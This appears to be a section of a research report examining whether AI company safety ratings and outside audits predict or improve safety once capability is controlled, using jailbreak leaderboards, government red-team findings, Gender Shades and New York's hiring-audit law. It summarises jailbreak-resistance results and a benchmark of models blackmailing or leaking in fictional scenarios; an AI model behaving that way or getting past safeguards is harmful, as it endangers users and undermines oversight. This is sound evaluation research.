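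### Measuring the controls

Capability is the easiest of the controls to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index and publishes upper and lower bounds for each model's score, which researchers can use to allow for noise in the control. Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combined nine evaluations. The index's composition changes between versions, so a study should take all its Intelligence Index scores from the same version.

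A researcher could also build a capability score with principal component analysis, as Ren and colleagues did. However, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that this method has no separate term for measurement error. If a model loses marks on one benchmark because of an awkward answer format, some of that loss ends up in its capability score. A latent factor model avoids this by estimating the error on each benchmark separately from the ability the benchmarks share.

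Training compute is harder to measure. For models whose compute isn't public, Ren and colleagues estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from). By this formula, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would have used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixteenth of the threshold in the Illinois law. But developers of closed models usually keep both numbers secret, so good estimates are missing for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI records its confidence in each compute estimate, so researchers can at least check whether their results depend on the doubtful ones.

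Disclosure has been getting worse. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists computing resources among the major gaps in disclosure. A study that dropped every model without a compute figure would lose most frontier models and keep mainly open-weight ones, whose safeguards are the easiest to remove. It would do better to keep the models without compute figures and use a range of plausible values for them.

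Revenue and headcount are rough measures of a developer's overall resources. Google, Meta and Alibaba publish accounts, but those cover advertising or online shopping as well as AI. Outsiders often have to rely on press reports for private companies' revenue, and funding from investors may matter more than revenue. Because the largest developers are hundreds of times richer than the smallest, a regression should probably use the logarithm of revenue, so that doubling revenue counts the same at any size.

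If AISI is right, safety spending is the most important control, but companies mostly don't disclose it. Researchers could count safety staff or published safety papers instead. But companies define "safety" work differently, and ratings already include some of the same evidence, such as the credit the Future of Life Institute gives for safety research. A study that used safety papers as a proxy for spending would therefore control for part of the rating itself, and could make a useful rating look worthless.

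## Do safety ratings predict outcomes among equally capable developers?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether safety ratings predict later outcomes among AI companies of similar capability or size. Raters tend to assume the link. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks for SaferAI. The median score was 18%, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would get 54%. They suggest that closing this gap could make AI substantially safer, but they state that this assumes better frameworks go with lower risk. As a reason for doubt, they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results.

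Two analyses partly substitute for the missing study. One tests benchmarks, which rate models instead of companies. The other is a rough calculation from companies' published grades and capability scores.

### Can one safety score predict another?

Wang and colleagues came closest to doing the missing study. They checked whether scores on agent-safety benchmarks predicted the same models' behavior in separate tests, after adjusting for capability as measured by MMLU and GPQA. One test measured how often a model avoided blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, and another measured how well it resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's refusals. The table gives the partial rank correlations, each based on 19 to 21 models.

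| Safety score | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm (doesn't complete harmful tasks) | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| InjecAgent (ignores hidden malicious instructions) | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| R-Judge (recognises harmless records) | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge (both kinds of record, weighted equally) | 0.04 | −0.20 |

Only the 0.72 correlation is statistically significant. It is large, with AgentHarm scores accounting for about half of the differences in jailbreak resistance that capability does not explain. But both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the result shows one test predicting a similar one. The estimate is also imprecise because the 19 models came from only eight developers. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers instead of single models, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

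None of the four scores significantly predicted blackmail and leaks. But with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.6, so it could easily have missed a weaker but useful one. For company ratings, this implies that a score may predict the behaviour it measures and very little else. A grade that averages dozens of indicators, most of them about documents and processes, has less in common with any particular outcome than AgentHarm has with a jailbreak test.

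The same study has more encouraging evidence that developers differ in ways a company rating could measure. On a larger panel of 41 models, Wang and colleagues removed the part of each safety score that capability could explain, then compared the seven developers with at least three models each. Developers still differed, with effect sizes of 0.34 for blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 to 1. If these are the common rank-based version of the statistic, chance alone would produce values of about 0.17 to 0.30 for seven developers, depending on their total number of models. The 0.34 is barely above that range, but the 0.57 is well above it, so equally capable models probably do differ in jailbreak resistance depending on who built them. This comparison doesn't show whether any rater can tell in advance which developers will do better.

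### How closely do the grades follow capability?

The table compares the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 scores with Epoch AI's capability index. It uses each company's highest-scoring model released before 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. For scale, Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points. The last two columns and the correlations below are this report's own calculations from these public figures.

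| Company | Safety grade | Safety score | Most capable model | Capability | Safety score expected from capability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.27 | 2.14 | +0.52 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | 2.67 | −0.39 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.07 | 1.58 | +0.43 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Muse Spark | 154.57 | 1.50 | −0.18 |
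| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | GLM-5.1 | 150.67 | 0.82 | +0.06 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.19 | 1.26 | −0.39 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.94 | 0.52 | +0.13 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.73 | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No current score | – | – | – |

Across the eight companies with a capability score, the correlation between safety and capability is 0.91, with a wide 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.98. If the two were unrelated, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about once in 500 times. The rank correlation is 0.93, because the two rankings differ only by three swaps between neighbours: Anthropic and OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and xAI and DeepSeek.

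Mistral's highest-scoring model in the Epoch AI data is Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, with 135.29. Using that score gives a correlation of 0.80 across all nine companies, but compares a year-old Mistral model with its rivals' latest. According to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Medium 3.5とo3*, Mistral's April 2026 model is about level with OpenAI's o3, which scores 147.10 on Epoch AI's index. Using 147.10 as a fairer guess for Mistral raises the correlation to 0.92, and Mistral comes last on both measures.

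Capability accounts for about 82% of the variance in the institute's safety scores among the eight companies, so someone could have guessed most of the ranking from a capability leaderboard alone. Only the remaining 18% could reflect information that the grades add.

None of the 37 indicators gives credit for a more capable model, so the correlation between grades and capability doesn't mean that the institute's reviewers are rewarding capability by mistake. The companies at the frontier may have more money for safety work. They may also run more dangerous-capability tests because their models are closer to being dangerous, or publish more because regulators and journalists watch them more closely. Any of these explanations would produce the same correlation. The grades may also be accurate because the most capable developers are the most careful, but they would then add little for someone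 who already knew the capability scores.

The pattern is less clear among companies closer in capability. The correlation is about 0.68 both within the top four companies by safety score and within the next four. With four companies in each group, neither figure means much, but we would expect a smaller correlation when the range of capability is narrower.

### What nine companies could show

Suppose that someone found a good outcome measure for all nine companies and wanted to know whether the grades predict it beyond capability. With nine companies and one control, six degrees of freedom remain, and the cut-off for a significant partial correlation at the 5% level is:

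2.447 / √(2.447² + 6) ≈ 0.71

With six degrees of freedom, the critical value of the t-distribution is 2.447, so a partial correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Very few predictors in social science are that strong. If the grades had a true partial correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, which would make them well worth having, a study of these nine companies would fail to detect it about three times in four.

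Because grades overlap with capability, they would need an even higher correlation with the outcome to show that they add information. Suppose that capability has a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome and 0.92 with the grades. If the grades added nothing beyond capability, their correlation with the outcome would be 0.92 × 0.7, or about 0.64. To reach a partial correlation of 0.71, they would need a correlation of 0.84 with the outcome. A correlation of 0.75 would look impressive on its own, but the partial correlation would be only about 0.38, far too small to distinguish from chance.

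Controlling for training compute as well isn't feasible because Epoch AI's data has a compute estimate for only one of the eight most capable models in the table, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each additional control would also use up another degree of freedom.

### A later outcome for four developers

FAR.AI's security leaderboard gives a small test of the grades. FAR.AI published it on 29 July 2026, eight weeks after the institute's evidence cut-off, so unlike the benchmarks that went into the grades, its results can't have influenced them.

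FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tests one model from each of four developers with the same automated attacks. It estimates the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A higher cost means stronger safeguards.

| Developer | Safety score, June 2026 | Model tested | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
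|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Google | 2.01 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.5 | $58 |

FAR.AI's order agrees with the institute's, but chance alone would produce this much agreement 1 time in 12. Four developers can be ranked in 24 ways, and two of those fit the result because FAR.AI couldn't separate Anthropic from OpenAI. With a tie at the top, no result could have shown stronger agreement, so this test could not have reached the 5% significance level.

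Capability scores from before June would have given almost the same forecast. They rank OpenAI first, then Anthropic, Google and xAI, which also matches FAR.AI's result. To test whether the grades add anything, we can compare the part of each safety score that capability doesn't account for, shown in the last column of the earlier table. Anthropic ranks highest (+0.52), followed by Google (+0.43), xAI (+0.13) and OpenAI (−0.39). OpenAI, whose model held, therefore ranks below the two developers whose models failed. Using the ordinary GPT-5.5 instead of the more capable Pro version shrinks OpenAI's shortfall to about 0.16, but OpenAI still ranks last.

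On this evidence, the grades would not have improved a June forecast of FAR.AI's results that already used the capability scores. Four cases are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

The grades appear to predict outcomes better if we use the capability of the models that FAR.AI tested. By July, xAI had caught up a good deal. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Grok 4.5 at 76 on its index of coding agents, compared with 77 for Claude Fable 5 and 80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Coding is only one kind of capability, but Artificial Analysis also reports that xAI, which it calls SpaceXAI, had come within single digits of the leading model since early June. A buyer comparing the capability of Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 would have seen little difference, but the institute had given Anthropic four times xAI's score, and finding a universal jailbreak would have cost at least 240 times as much for Anthropic's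 model as for xAI's.

This pair comes closest so far to a comparison of equally capable developers, and the rating correctly predicted the outcome. But it is only one pair, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right. The example does show how a company rating could be useful. A developer can close a capability gap within months, and if its approach to safety changes more slowly, an old grade is still informative about a new model.

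FAR.AI's costs also have limits as an outcome measure. They apply to a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks, so a model that withstood every tested attack could still be vulnerable to others, and the top two may differ more than they appear to.

### Google's result

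Google is the strongest counterexample to the idea that resources explain safety. It is wealthy, but its model's safeguards were closer to xAI's than to Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Missing technology doesn't explain the result either, because according to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known class with defences that other developers already use.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have done worse partly because it is older. Google released it in February 2026, nearly four months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI says that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, so a few more months of work might have narrowed the gap, but probably would not have closed it, since it was more than fortyfold. Google may also have given its best protections to other models or cared less about this kind of misuse than its rivals did.

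xAI shows the same thing with computing power. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, put training compute at 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5. If these are roughly right, xAI used more than seven times as much compute on a flagship model as OpenAI did, and went on to have the weakest safeguards of the four. A forecaster armed only with those compute estimates would have done worse than one with the institute's grades.

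A rating could help here by identifying which rich developers have paid for strong safeguards, but the institute's grades gave only a weak hint about Google. They put it 0.27 points behind OpenAI and 1.36 points ahead of xAI, so a reader would have expected Google's safeguards to resemble OpenAI's. Even the current-harms domain, which is supposed to cover how well safeguards withstand attack, has the same grade of C for both companies. (That domain also covers privacy, watermarking and military use, among other things, so a C can reflect quite different strengths.)

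Part of the problem is that the institute grades a company and FAR.AI tests one of its models. A company's grade can go down because of its military contracts or its whistleblowing policy, neither of which makes a model easier to jailbreak. A model may also be easier or harder to jailbreak than its developer's models usually are. The adjusted figure from Failure-First Research's data suggests that 23% of the variation in jailbreak resistance is between companies. If so, even a perfect rating of companies would have a correlation of only √0.23, or 0.48, with the result for one randomly chosen model.

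A fairer test of a company rating would average several models from each developer, or count how many fall below some minimum. FAR.AI argues that attackers who fail with one model will try others, so a developer's weakest widely available model may matter more to the public than its flagship.

### Do the raters agree with each other?

When there are few outcomes to check ratings against, agreement between raters can look like a good substitute, because a ranking that several organisations reach independently is less likely to reflect one reviewer's prejudices.

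Five companies have scores from both the institute and Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI. The SaferAI scores are 34% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 21% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 16% for xAI. The two rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, so their rank correlation is 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible orderings would agree at least this closely.

But for the same five companies, the institute's ranking also has a rank correlation of 0.9 with capability, and SaferAI's has a correlation of 0.8. The two safety rankings therefore match each other about as closely as each matches a capability leaderboard. Some of the agreement between them could arise because both raters knew which developers were leading, or because of whatever makes those developers' paperwork better.

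They also share evidence, because the institute's safety-frameworks domain draws on SaferAI's work. The institute based its indicator on technical safety research on AI Lab Watch's tracking of what companies publish, adding newer papers and companies that the project had left out. The frameworks domain is a sixth of the overall grade. If reviewers weighted the existential-safety indicators equally, the research indicator would be a quarter of another sixth, so the two sources would feed into about 21% of the grade.

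That leaves most of the grade free of borrowed material, so sharing on this scale can't explain all of the agreement. The larger overlap is that all three raters depend heavily on what companies publish, so they may agree and still be wrong. If a company describes careful procedures that it doesn't follow, every rater who reads the description will make the same mistake, and another rating from the same documents won't reveal it.

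Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is more distinct, since it measures disclosure across the whole process of building a model. xAI tied for last place on it in 2025, which roughly agrees with the F the institute gave the company, but secretive companies score lower on both indexes, however safe their models are.

SaferAI's scores do not seem to reflect only wealth. Microsoft and Amazon got 18% and Nvidia 16%, near the middle of the twelve companies, although all three are among the richest in the world. G42, a much smaller company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which may explain its high score, since SaferAI knew what a good score required. The smaller developers Magic and Cohere were at or near the bottom, so size may still make some difference.

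Disagreement among raters can be more informative than agreement, particularly when differences in capability don't indicate which company is safer. Google and Meta are the best example. Their most capable models before June were half a point apart on Epoch AI's index, well within its margin of error. The institute gave Google 2.01 and Meta 1.32. AI Lab Watch rated them further apart, at 20% and 5%, while SaferAI put Meta ahead by one point.

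Stelling and colleagues scored only explicit commitments in the frameworks. Meta makes more detailed commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, whereas Google's framework relies more on wording that leaves the company free to decide later. Other raters also count research and model documentation, where Google does better. Stelling and colleagues see the ratings as complementary because they measure different things, as corporate sustainability ratings do. A customer choosing between Google and Meta still needs to know which of those things predicts safer models. FAR.AI's first leaderboard included no Meta model, so its results can't show which rater was more accurate.

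## Does being audited make an AI developer's systems safer?

To find out whether an audit improves safety, researchers need to compare audited developers with similar unaudited ones. The closest comparison of this kind in AI is *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which retested face-analysis software from three companies whose faults an earlier audit had made public, and tested software from two companies that audit had not covered.

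### Naming companies in public

The earlier audit, Gender Shades, tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess whether a person in a photograph is a man or a woman. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran it in May 2017 on photographs of roughly equal numbers of men and women, and of people with lighter and darker skin. In December 2017 they sent the companies their paper with the company names removed. The names became public in February 2018, and The New York Times covered the audit.

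Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small company that sells face recognition. In the table, the gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates.

| Company | In the 2017 audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
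| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 |

In 2018, all five services made the most errors on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men. Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. At the three audited companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points in 15 months. The rate for lighter-skinned men had fallen by at most 0.3 points, but it was already low.

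Company size doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. Amazon's revenue and headcount were comparable to those of IBM and Microsoft, yet it had the worst results of the five companies, including tiny Kairos. IBM and Microsoft also mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their improved versions, which is more direct evidence that the audit led to the improvements than any comparison of error rates.

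The big weakness is that nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we don't know whether they improved too. The audited companies' overall error rates fell by an average of 7.2 points. If Amazon had started at 15.9% and Kairos at 13.8%, they would have improved just as much, and the audit would appear to have achieved nothing. That seems unlikely, because both would have started out worse than IBM, the worst of the three audited companies. But Raji and Buolamwini accept that they can't draw conclusions about how fast Amazon and Kairos improved.

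Five companies is also a small sample. There are ten ways to pick three companies out of five, so even if the audit had no effect, the three audited companies would rank as the top three by chance 1 time in 10.

Raji and Buolamwini didn't choose the comparison companies at random, either. They added Amazon after it emerged that police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the original study. Kairos therefore knew about the findings and may have started to act on them, in which case the comparison would understate the audit's effect. (Buolamwini was also evaluating the impact of her own audit.)

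My reading of the evidence would be that Gender Shades did speed up the fixes, but that conclusion covers a particular kind of audit.

Buolamwini and Gebru named several competitors at once in the national press for a fault that anyone could measure. A confidential review of a single developer would put much less pressure on that developer.

The fixes may also have been narrow, since fixing the fault that an audit measures doesn't necessarily fix related ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

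IBM's update shows why outsiders had to do the retest. In its own version of the audit, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence.

### Faults that outsiders found and developers fixed

The most direct evidence that outside testing makes today's frontier models safer is that developers have repaired faults the testers found. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of such repairs on 12 September 2025, describing their work with AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States.

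OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI tested prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tested them again, with meetings about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforces its policies or by retraining its classifiers. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger over this period.

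CAISI found two further vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of a user's session. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. But CAISI was testing the released product, so the fix doesn't count as a benefit of pre-deployment testing.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", which screen conversations for attempts to get past a model's safeguards. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the testers found vulnerabilities before and after release. Anthropic patched some individually, and one finding led it to restructure its safeguards to address a whole class of attacks. The restructuring is more useful than a patch because it could also stop attacks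 that nobody has tried yet.

The two institutes' announcements add little independent confirmation. NIST, which houses CAISI, says the work led to concrete security improvements, but both it and the UK AI Security Institute refer readers to the companies' posts for details. The developers therefore decided which successes the public heard about. Neither post gives the number of faults left unfixed or the number fixed before release.

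Sometimes nobody outside the company has confirmed that a fix worked. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how effective the final version was.

### Would the developer's own staff have found them?

A repair shows that a fault existed and the developer fixed it. To credit the outside testers with making the model safer, we also need to know that the developer's staff would have missed the fault or found it later. OpenAI says only that outside experts help it spot issues "we might otherwise miss".

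OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the model went through the company's full suite of safety evaluations before release, including targeted attempts to misuse its cyber and biology skills. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in six hours. This suggests that OpenAI's staff had missed it, although they may have been running their own tests at the same time and might have found it soon afterward.

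Developers also search for faults on a scale that few outsiders could match. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 hours of computing, equivalent to running about 80 Nvidia A100 chips for a year. A poorer developer can't afford such a search, so the same outside test might add much more to its safety than to OpenAI's.

Outsiders are more likely to add value when they know things the developer doesn't. Both companies mention the governments' expertise in national security, which a company can't easily hire. CAISI's team combined specialists in conventional cybersecurity and AI agents, and even they thought at first that OpenAI's defences made the two vulnerabilities useless to an attacker.

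A developer could measure what outside testers add by logging the faults its own staff find. Suppose the outsiders report 12 faults, and staff working separately had already logged 9 of them, so the outsiders added 3. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults neither team found. Staff caught 75% of the outsiders' faults, so if they logged 30 in all, those are perhaps 75% of a total of 40. The two teams together found 33, which leaves about 7.

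This estimate assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and that the two teams search independently. The second assumption fails for Anthropic, which gave the government testers a list of known vulnerabilities. Testers with such a list will look elsewhere, so the two teams' findings will overlap little and the company's own staff will look worse than they are.

The number of repairs can also overstate how much safer the public is. OpenAI let AISI see the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. It says that this helped AISI find some faults that real attackers would have had much more trouble reaching. (Outside tests can also cause harm themselves, as the break-ins during Irregular's tests did.)

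On the other hand, one repair can benefit many later models. OpenAI retests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, so AISI's discovery of a fault in 2025 may still be improving safety in models that AISI never examined. A study of only the tested model would not measure this benefit.

The effect of being audited is hard to separate from everything else a developer does. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques, but it also continued its internal and external testing. If the test set includes jailbreaks that OpenAI had already trained against, the improvement would look larger than it is.

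### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI reported a fortyfold rise in expert effort from comparing two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than 7 hours in the second. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

This comparison doesn't show that testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) caused the difference, although AISI does work with developers to strengthen their safeguards. The two systems are different, and AISI had no untested system to compare them with. AISI doesn't name the systems, so we can't tell whether the same company built both.

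Several defences also changed at once. AISI attributes recent progress to new kinds of safety training, additional real-time monitoring, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Outside testing contributes most obviously to the last of these. If each of the three had multiplied the effort required for a jailbreak by the same amount, each would account for a factor of about 3.5 (3.5 × 3.5 × 3.5 is roughly 42), and outside testing could account for part of one of those factors. The real split could be very different, and nobody has published tests that measure it by switching off one defence at a time.

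The 10 minutes also depended partly on luck, because the expert could defeat the first system with a weakness that was already public, whereas the second needed a new attack. Looking up an attack is much quicker than inventing one, so some of the difference in time reflects which weaknesses happened to be public.

Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI found much less progress in others. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Outside testing may therefore make attacks harder, but it hasn't prevented them, and how much harder seems to depend on what the developer does with the findings.

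### Do public grades move companies?

If companies dislike scoring badly, a published grade could improve safety even if it revealed no hidden faults. The Future of Life Institute graded seven companies in both Summer 2025 and Summer 2026, and their average score rose from 1.40 to 1.47. That rise is about a fifth of the gap between neighbouring grades such as C and C+.

Individual grades moved in both directions, which the average doesn't show. Of the eight companies that also appeared in the Winter 2025 edition, only Meta has since improved its letter grade. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek dropped, and the other three stayed the same.

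Changes to the index could have hidden some real improvement. For Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute added two indicators to its current-harms domain, on major safety incidents and military use. Suppose a company scores 2.0 on the domain's seven older indicators and zero on both new ones. If reviewers weight all nine equally, its domain score falls to 1.56 and its overall score falls by 0.07, which is as much as the average rose. A new reviewer also joined the panel. Reviewers may also expect more of companies as models become more dangerous, although the grading scale is meant to be absolute.

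Even a large rise would be hard to interpret, because the institute grades all of these companies and we have no ungraded ones to compare them with. The institute also reports that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached, so the laws, rather than the grades, may have prompted those changes.

The clearest evidence against the grades' influence is that companies have backed away from safety pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-graded companies in the index, had each pledged to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. While the institute was grading them, all four weakened or dropped those pledges, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost".

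They had little to lose in the index by doing so. Safety frameworks make up a sixth of the overall grade, so even if a weaker pledge lowered a company's grade in that domain by a full letter, its overall score would fall by only 0.17. Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place. A company that paused, however, could lose its position in the market. Companies might still take easier steps to improve their grades, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy.

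Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the institute notes that each statement applies only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index moved more, rising from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, but most of that gain had disappeared by 2025. For the 2024 edition, the researchers began asking developers to submit reports, and developers disclosed some information they had never published. The rating process therefore changed what companies disclosed, at least for a while. The later fall is harder to interpret because the 2025 edition used different indicators and covered a different set of companies.

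### A law that produced few audits

If voluntary audits and grades have little effect, a government could make audits compulsory. New York City tried this for hiring software. Its Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, took effect in 2023 and bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to help choose staff unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers and agencies must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

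The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 24/30, or 0.8. An independent auditor has to calculate these ratios by race and gender, and the employer has to publish them.

Very few employers published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months, in a city with thousands of employers. It suggests a likely reason is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer whose tool has an unfavorable ratio can conclude that the tool doesn't count. Penalties start at only $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

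The rules also don't specify whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. In some circumstances, an employer can rely on data from other employers' use of the same tool. Two audits can therefore both comply with the law but measure quite different things.

We can't calculate a compliance rate from the 19 audits because nobody knows how many employers use tools that the law covers. Some employers may have ignored the law. Others may have stopped using such tools to avoid an audit, which could have made hiring fairer if the tools were biased. We can't distinguish between these responses by counting published audits.

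The Illinois law on frontier developers leaves less room for evasion because revenue and training compute determine who needs an audit. But New York's experience shows why studies should not treat a legal requirement as proof of an audit. A study that classed every New York employer as "audited" from 2023 onwards would mostly measure employers that had published no audit.

### Deterrence

Defenders of audits can reply that all this evidence leaves out what developers do before an audit. Tax inspections, for example, work partly by making people honest before an inspector arrives. If developers fix faults because they expect an audit, the auditors will find little, and a count of their findings will miss most of the benefit.

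The prospect of an audit gives a company a financial reason to fix a fault beforehand if the expected loss from auditors finding it is greater than the cost of the fix. Suppose the fix costs $1 million and a bad finding would cost the company $5 million. If auditors have a 30% chance of finding the fault, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so fixing it is cheaper. If the company can negotiate the audit's scope so that the chance falls to 10%, the expected loss is $500,000, and leaving the fault alone is cheaper. Most frontier developers still have a say in what outsiders test and publish, which weakens deterrence even if the testers are excellent.

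The Gender Shades case offers slight evidence of deterrence. IBM released its new version in 66 days, compared with 189 for Microsoft and 190 for Megvii. If the count starts from the private notice in December 2017, IBM's update came out just before Buolamwini presented the findings at a conference, and she presented IBM's new results alongside the old ones. A company that knows a bad result is about to become public has a strong reason to hurry. But IBM was responding to a fault that auditors had already found, which is easier than fixing faults before an audit finds them.

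The deterrence argument can also become impossible to refute if its defenders count any faults found as evidence that audits work and a lack of findings as evidence that audits deterred the faults. To avoid this, defenders should say in advance what deterrence would look like. If audits do deter faults, developers would be expected to start improving when they learn that an audit is coming, and to improve more in the areas auditors will check than in others.

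The Illinois law makes such a test possible, because developers have known since July 2026 that compulsory audits begin in January 2028. If the audits deter careless practices, some of the improvement should appear before the first audit, and a researcher who uses 2027 as the "before" year would underestimate the law's effect. But any improvement in those 18 months could also come from better technology or from the shock of the 2026 break-ins. The law covers nearly every major frontier developer, so researchers have no similar group of unaudited developers for comparison. Some other industries do have a comparison group, because regulators and researchers there have chosen at random whom to inspect.

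## What do audits and ratings in other industries add once size is controlled?

Random inspection is rare even outside AI. Most evidence from other industries compares organisations that chose different auditors or certifiers, and those that chose the most prestigious ones are usually the biggest. Researchers in financial auditing have argued longest about how to separate the effect of the auditor from the effect of size.

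### Are the biggest audit firms better?

Four firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) audit most large companies. Accounting researchers call them the Big Four, or the "Big N", because there were once eight. Their clients' accounts tend to show fewer signs of manipulation than other companies' accounts. Either these auditors make accounts more reliable, or large, well-run companies both keep good accounts and hire Big Four auditors.

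The textbook chapter *Matching* shows how closely the choice of auditor follows company size. In its 2019 data, Big Four firms audited 16% of companies worth $1 million to $10 million, 58% of those worth $100 million to $1 billion, and 97% of those worth $10 billion to $100 billion. Above $100 billion, only two companies seemed to have an auditor outside the Big Four. One was LVMH, which Ernst & Young, a Big Four firm, audits in part. The other was Vanjia, which had apparently reported 8,550 million shares when it had 30 million, inflating its value. The Big Four's clients of that size therefore have no real comparison group.

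Where a comparison is possible, controlling for company size in a regression may not fully remove its effect. The same chapter simulates 5,000 companies whose audit quality depends on their size and on chance, but not on who audits them. A regression that controls for market value still shows a highly statistically significant Big Four advantage of 2.33 points, when the chance variation in quality has a standard deviation of 1 point.

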